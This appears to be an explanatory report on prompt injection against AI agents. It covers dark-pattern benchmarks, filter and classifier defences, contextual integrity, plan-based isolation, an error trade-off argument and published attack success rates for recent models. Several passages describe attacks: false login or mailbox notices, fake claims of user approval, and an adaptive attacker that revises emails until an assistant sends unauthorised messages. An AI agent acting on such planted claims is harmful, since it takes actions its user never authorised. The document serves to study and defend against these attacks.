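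The agents ran on different software, but the designs probably explain much of the gap. In the published *SusBench* example, a less prominent button for continuing on the website appeared beside the false requirement, and such a requirement is much less convincing when the agent can see another way to continue. Cuvin and colleagues used an agent's attempts at each task to make their designs harder, and agents could find some of the ways around them only by exploring or reasoning.

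In *SusBench*, both people and agents did worst with designs that made no open demand. Across both groups, they avoided preselected options in 29% of cases and hidden information, such as an extra fee that appeared only after a click, in 11%. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) attributes agents' failures to blind spots in their procedures and a tendency to prioritize finishing the task over protecting the user.

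In tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 resisted official-looking pop-ups but paid a total inflated by 20% in every run that reached the checkout, even after detailed instructions to check that the total matched the listed prices. It caught the error more often when the total was one and a half times or twice the correct amount.

GPT-5.1 was also the most vulnerable of the five models in *CLAWSAFETY*, where attacks through workspace files succeeded 90.0% of the time. A developer who had tested it only with pop-ups would have thought it almost impossible to mislead. Nguyen and colleagues measured average attack success rates of 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5 Nano. These rates don't show which of the three best resisted the planted text, because they don't show how often each model encountered it. They also come from attacks written in advance, whereas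 an adaptive attack would change after each refusal.

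## What defences can check, and what they cannot

To stop an agent from clicking the false mailbox notice, a developer can filter the notice's wording, train the model to judge such notices better, or have software check facts the attacker doesn't control, such as who sent the notice and what the user authorised. All of these defences can also block genuine notices. As Siu and colleagues point out, a defence that ignores context interferes with legitimate work when developers apply it everywhere, or leaves gaps when they apply it too narrowly.

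### Filters that read the wording

The simplest filters look for text that doesn't read like ordinary language. They use a language model to calculate perplexity, which measures how hard each token is to predict from the tokens before it:

$$\text{perplexity}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity filter would probably have caught the strings of odd characters that were the most successful manipulation technique in the TRAP benchmark, because random characters have a high perplexity. But a false notice in fluent English is about as predictable as a real one, so a filter strict enough to catch it would also block much of the genuine mail. Even a lenient filter may block product codes and software logs.

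Other filters are classifiers trained on examples of known injections. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of these, Meta's Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on their paired work emails, where only one email in each pair claimed authority. They measured AUROC, which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen authority email a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect classifier would score 1 and guessing would score 0.5. Across all 8,400 emails, Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59. Prompt Guard scored 0.43, which means it gave the neutral email the higher suspicion score slightly more often than not.

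This was a hard test for the classifiers, because the researchers had left out the override phrases that such filters learn to detect. They also made sure that both emails in a pair mentioned the user's assistant. A classifier trained on similar pairs could probably learn to spot claims of approval. But it would also flag true claims, since companies do approve routine actions in advance and the text of an email doesn't show whether the company did so. A filter that looked only for commands would miss false statements, which agents also act on.

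False alarms are a serious problem because most emails are harmless. Suppose, as an invented example, that one email in 1,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 5% of harmless emails. Out of 100,000 emails, it would flag 90 attacks and 4,995 harmless emails, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. An agent that discarded every flagged email would lose about 55 harmless emails for each attack it blocked.

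### What developers tell their models

Developers also write down how a model should treat such claims. In its 2026 constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from Claude, Anthropic tells the model to be sceptical of appeals to "special authority or urgency" and often to treat them as a reason to report a concern. If another agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a possibly mistaken report that someone gave approval. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which by default gives no authority to text in tool outputs, also tells models not to let lower-ranked text change how they interpret higher-ranked principles. This applies whether the text contains an order, a moral appeal (such as a claim that people will die) or a clever argument.

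Under either document, an agent should treat the mailbox notice as evidence that somebody wrote a claim about blocked messages on this page. It may look into the claim but has no duty to obey the notice. The agent remains nearly as useful, because it can still act on the claim if it is true and fixing the problem serves the user's request.

The principles deal better with trust framing than with false prerequisites. An agent could follow them perfectly, treat the notice only as information, and still conclude that it has to click the button to find the email. The principles also depend on training, which doesn't always have the intended effect. Training SecAlign to resist injections, for example, made it more likely to send emails its user hadn't authorised.

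### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an agent needs to judge whether an action is appropriate in its context, and that separating instructions from data can't settle this. They borrow contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting. For instance, a patient can properly tell a doctor about an illness, but the doctor shouldn't tell the patient's employer.

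Each norm has five parameters: the sender, the receiver, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition that makes the flow acceptable, such as consent). Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from disclosures to actions by treating an action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whoever it affects. The table applies this to an email whose sender asks an assistant to confirm receipt of a contract and says the user has already approved such replies.

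| Parameter | Question for the agent | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is really asking? | The supplier, or someone posing as the supplier |
| Receiver | Who will get the result? | Whoever reads the reply |
| Subject | Whose data or interests does it affect? | The user and the user's company |
| Information type | What would the agent disclose or do? | Confirm that the company has the contract |
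| Transmission principle | What authorises it? | The user's approval, according to the email |

A trust framing supplies a false value for one of these parameters. This may be the sender, as when a stranger's notice looks like the mail service's own, or the authorisation, as when an email falsely states that the user agreed to something. The action might well be appropriate if the value were true, so the same sentence can be harmless in one email and an attack in another.

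False prerequisites are harder to fit into this scheme. After identifying the parameters, an agent must still decide whether the action is legitimate, for example whether it serves the user's interests. The claim that older messages won't load affects that decision by making the click seem helpful. It also widens what the user appears to have authorised, since someone who asks for an email presumably wants the agent to do whatever is reasonably necessary to reach it.

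The theory covers what an agent should find out, but not how. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves say it isn't a solution. Users delegate in casual and ambiguous language, and reasonable people disagree about what is appropriate.

### An attacker that learns from refusals

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian next tested how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 could judge these matters against an attacker that could adapt. The user had authorised the assistant only to read email, and a second instance of the same model wrote emails to try to get it to send a message anyway. After each attempt, a judge model assessed whether the assistant had treated the claimed authorisation as the user's own instruction or as something the sender said, and the attacker used this feedback to write the next email. The attacker had three separate series of up to 15 emails in each of the 150 scenarios, and a single unauthorised message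 counted as a success for the attacker.

The original authority emails succeeded in one of 150 scenarios (0.67%), while the adaptive attack succeeded in 145 (96.7%). In a published example, the assistant recognised the original claim of approval as coming from a third party and refused. By the end of the series, it treated a similar claim as the user's own words.

Most of this increase came from a better opening strategy rather than from rewriting after a refusal. The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases, which matches 89 of the 145 successes. The attacker knew the assistant's system prompt, which an outsider rarely would, and had instructions on which kinds of false authorisation were likely to be convincing.

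Attackers didn't always need knowledge of the target, though. The researchers tested the best emails on other models without adapting them further, and 92.6% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4. An attacker could therefore refine an email on one model and then send it once to an agent running another.

The assistant also lacked an obvious safeguard, because its system prompt told it to send messages it considered appropriate without asking the user first. The test therefore shows how badly a model's judgement can fail when the model cannot verify a claim. An agent that could check with its user might have done much better.

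### Who sent it, and who authorised it

A complete check would identify which input led the agent to choose an action, trace that input to its source, determine whether the action served a task the user had authorised, and ensure that information didn't cross permission boundaries. The same order to delete a file, for example, may be part of a clean-up the user requested or an attempt to destroy data, and only the source and the task can distinguish the two. Siu and colleagues, who set out these requirements, describe the necessary information with "oracle functions", which define what a perfect mechanism would do without assuming that anyone can build it, as researchers do in cryptography.

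Existing defences approximate parts of this check. A cryptographic signature can show that a message really came from the mail service, which defeats a simple forgery of the sender. But it doesn't show that the sender has any authority over the agent, and someone who has broken into a colleague's account can send properly signed messages. Many legitimate messages have no signature, so an agent that ignored all unsigned messages would miss real requests. Signatures also don't help with a notice in a screenshot unless the software gives the model the source of each part of the screen.

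Asking the user is the most direct way to check whether they authorised an action. But it takes up time the agent is supposed to save, and people who have to approve dozens of routine steps may stop reading the questions. A sensible compromise is to ask only before consequential actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Even then, the agent has to describe the situation accurately. An agent that wrongly believes a login is required may tell the user so, and the user may agree for the same reason the agent did.

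Users can also set limits in advance. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email asked for an internal action that the user had authorised and a message to an outside contact that the user had not authorised. The emails didn't forge any authority, but GPT-5.2 still contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two, while all three still completed nearly all the authorised work. Setting a limit takes little effort and is effective if the user thinks of the right one, but a limit that is too broad could prevent the agent from doing useful work.

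Examples of normal requests also help. In another 300 scenarios, a user gave an agent permission to handle one kind of request from a particular person, who later asked for something outside that permission. The table shows how often agents complied, with and without a history of one to ten legitimate requests.

| Model | No history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
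| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

With the history, the agents still carried out at least 93% of legitimate requests, so it did not make them too cautious. However, it helped a great deal only with Claude. It also creates another opportunity for attack, because anyone who can influence the early requests can shape what the agent treats as normal. The fraudulent websites exploited a similar kind of trust by giving coding agents five pages of good advice before a harmful instruction.

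### Whether the task is really blocked

An agent can test whether a prerequisite is false without knowing who wrote it. In the mailbox, it can close the notice, scroll down and see whether the older messages load. On a shopping site, it can look for a way to check out without an account. These checks take a few extra turns and do no harm when the agent can undo them. Unlike a blanket refusal to deal with pop-ups, they would also let the agent clear real obstacles.

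As part of a broader proposal to verify the intent behind on-screen messages, Lu and colleagues suggest filtering interruptions that claim to block the task, but they did not test this. Real login pages and cookie banners also block tasks, so a filter that reacted to the claim alone would often stop agents unnecessarily. A filter that prompted the agent to try another route first would be more useful.

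An agent can't expose every false prerequisite by trying another route. If it reads on a page that a payment will miss today's cut-off unless it sends a letter, it can't check that claim by scrolling. It would need the finance department's records or someone who knows the rules. Waiting to see what happens would make the payment late if the deadline were real.

### Keeping outside text away from decisions

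A stricter design prevents untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. The agent plans from the user's request before it reads anything from outside, and the software then allows only the steps in that plan. If the user asked for the oldest unread email, the plan might include opening the mailbox, scrolling and reading, but not clicking on notices. A notice can't add a step to the plan, however official or urgent it sounds.

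This protects against persuasion better than asking the model to be careful, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement of the text. But agents often need to learn what to do from what they read. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If the approval is real, the assistant may need to act on it, which it can't do if the email isn't allowed to influence its actions. The problem is even bigger when a user asks an agent to work through the steps in a document, since those steps are the task.

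Restricting which actions an agent can take also doesn't guarantee that the details of those actions are correct. If the plan allows the agent to read an invoice and pay it, a false account number in the invoice can send the money to a thief without adding a step. To catch this, the software would have to check the number against a source the attacker doesn't control, such as the company's existing records. Isolation is therefore more useful for narrow tasks whose steps the developer can predict than for the open-ended work that makes agents attractive.

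### When true and false notices look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's impossibility argument, described earlier, applies to true and false notices that still look identical after all these checks. Let $O(w)$ be everything the agent observes in situation $w$, including its memory and the results of any checks. If $O(w^+) = O(w^-)$, where the notice is true in $w^+$ and false in $w^-$, the agent must act on the notice with the same probability $p$ in both situations.

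The share of false notices it obeys and the share of true ones it refuses therefore always add up to 1:

$$p + (1-p) = 1.$$

| Probability of acting | False notices obeyed | True notices refused |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.9$ | 90% | 10% |
| $p = 0.1$ | 10% | 90% |

Training the agent to be more suspicious moves it from the first row towards the second. The two error rates are equal at $p = 0.5$, and at any other value one of them is above a half. An agent that always makes the same decision is wrong every time in one of the two situations.

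Some values of $p$ are still better than others. Imagine 1,000 notices that look identical, of which 10 are false. With $p = 0.9$, the agent would on average obey 9 false notices and refuse 99 true ones. With $p = 0.1$, it would obey 1 false notice and refuse 891 true ones. The first policy makes far fewer mistakes, and it is better if refusing a true notice only wastes some time and obeying a false one does little more harm. But if obeying a false notice does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a true one, the total harm is 9,099 units under the first policy and 1,891 under the second, so the second is better. A developer can reasonably let an agent act freely on notices about page layout and be much stricter about payments.

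A new check can let the agent tell true notices from false ones. If scrolling reveals the older messages when the notice is false but not when it is true, then $O(w^+)$ and $O(w^-)$ differ. The agent can then act on every true notice and reject every false one, which reduces both error rates to zero.

Most checks are less reliable than this. Suppose a check exposes a share $s$ of false notices but also wrongly discredits a share $e$ of true ones. The agent refuses whenever the check fails and otherwise acts with probability $p$. It then obeys $(1-s)p$ of the false notices and refuses $e + (1-e)(1-p)$ of the true ones, so the error rates add up to

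$$1 - p(s-e).$$

With $p = 0.9$, a check that exposes 80% of false notices and never discredits a true one reduces the share of false notices obeyed from 90% to 18%. The agent still refuses 10% of true notices, so the sum of the error rates falls from 1 to 0.28. With $p = 0.1$, the same check lowers the sum only to 0.92, because the agent still refuses most of the notices that pass. A good check therefore helps little if the agent is too suspicious to act on its results. The original trade-off still applies to notices that pass the check, whether true or false. Attackers will try to write false notices that pass, which lowers $s$.

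The theorem does not establish whether identical pairs exist in a particular deployment, or how common they are. It also assumes that someone has decided which actions are appropriate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also show that if every available set of checks leaves at least one such pair, no choice among those sets removes the trade-off completely. They expect such cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy, but they do not prove this.

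The argument is strongest for an agent that must decide alone. An agent that can ask the user has another check, and a reliable answer tells it which of the two situations it is in. The claim in the paper's title, that agents "may always" fall for injections, is reasonable for fully autonomous agents working with outsiders whose claims they can't verify. It would be too pessimistic for an agent that handles a few predictable tasks and asks before doing anything serious.

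### How often recent models resist

AI companies now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the reports they release with new models. Companies use different tests, so the results are more useful for tracking one company's progress than for ranking companies.

In Anthropic's results, attack success depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded in 17.8% of cases without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

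If every attempt had carried an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 30 attempts. But about a fifth of cases held out for 200, which suggests that some situations were much harder to exploit than others. The average success rate per attempt therefore can't show how long a particular agent would withstand a persistent attacker.

A coding environment doesn't guarantee safety. VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment in 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The Decoder reported results from a more general Gray Swan test that gave attackers 15 attempts, and browser results for Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5.

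OpenAI reports higher failure rates for indirect attacks than for direct ones. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's October figures for the newer GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% resistance to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones, so 2.87% of the indirect attacks succeeded.

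| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan general test | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan general test | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Not comparable | 0% |
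| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average rate | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average rate | 2.87% |

VentureBeat's account calls the attacker adaptive in only one of the table's tests, the coding test of Opus 4.8. Fifteen attempts give an attacker more chances, but an attack is adaptive only if the attacker uses earlier refusals to rewrite it. OpenAI's averages don't show what would happen if someone kept revising one email. If attempts on GPT-6 Sol were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. The results for Opus 4.6 show that assuming independence can be badly wrong.

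The 0% result for Opus 5 is impressive but doesn't prove that the model is immune. If the true attack success rate were 2.3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 129 independent scenarios. The result also carries over to real use only if the scenarios resemble the attacks that real users face.

The security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only one it knows of with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor bases the attacks on real incidents and runs them during long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. If the company is right, Gemini 4 Carbon withstands most existing tests but not every realistic attack. However, PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from finding a weakness that others missed.

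These figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.
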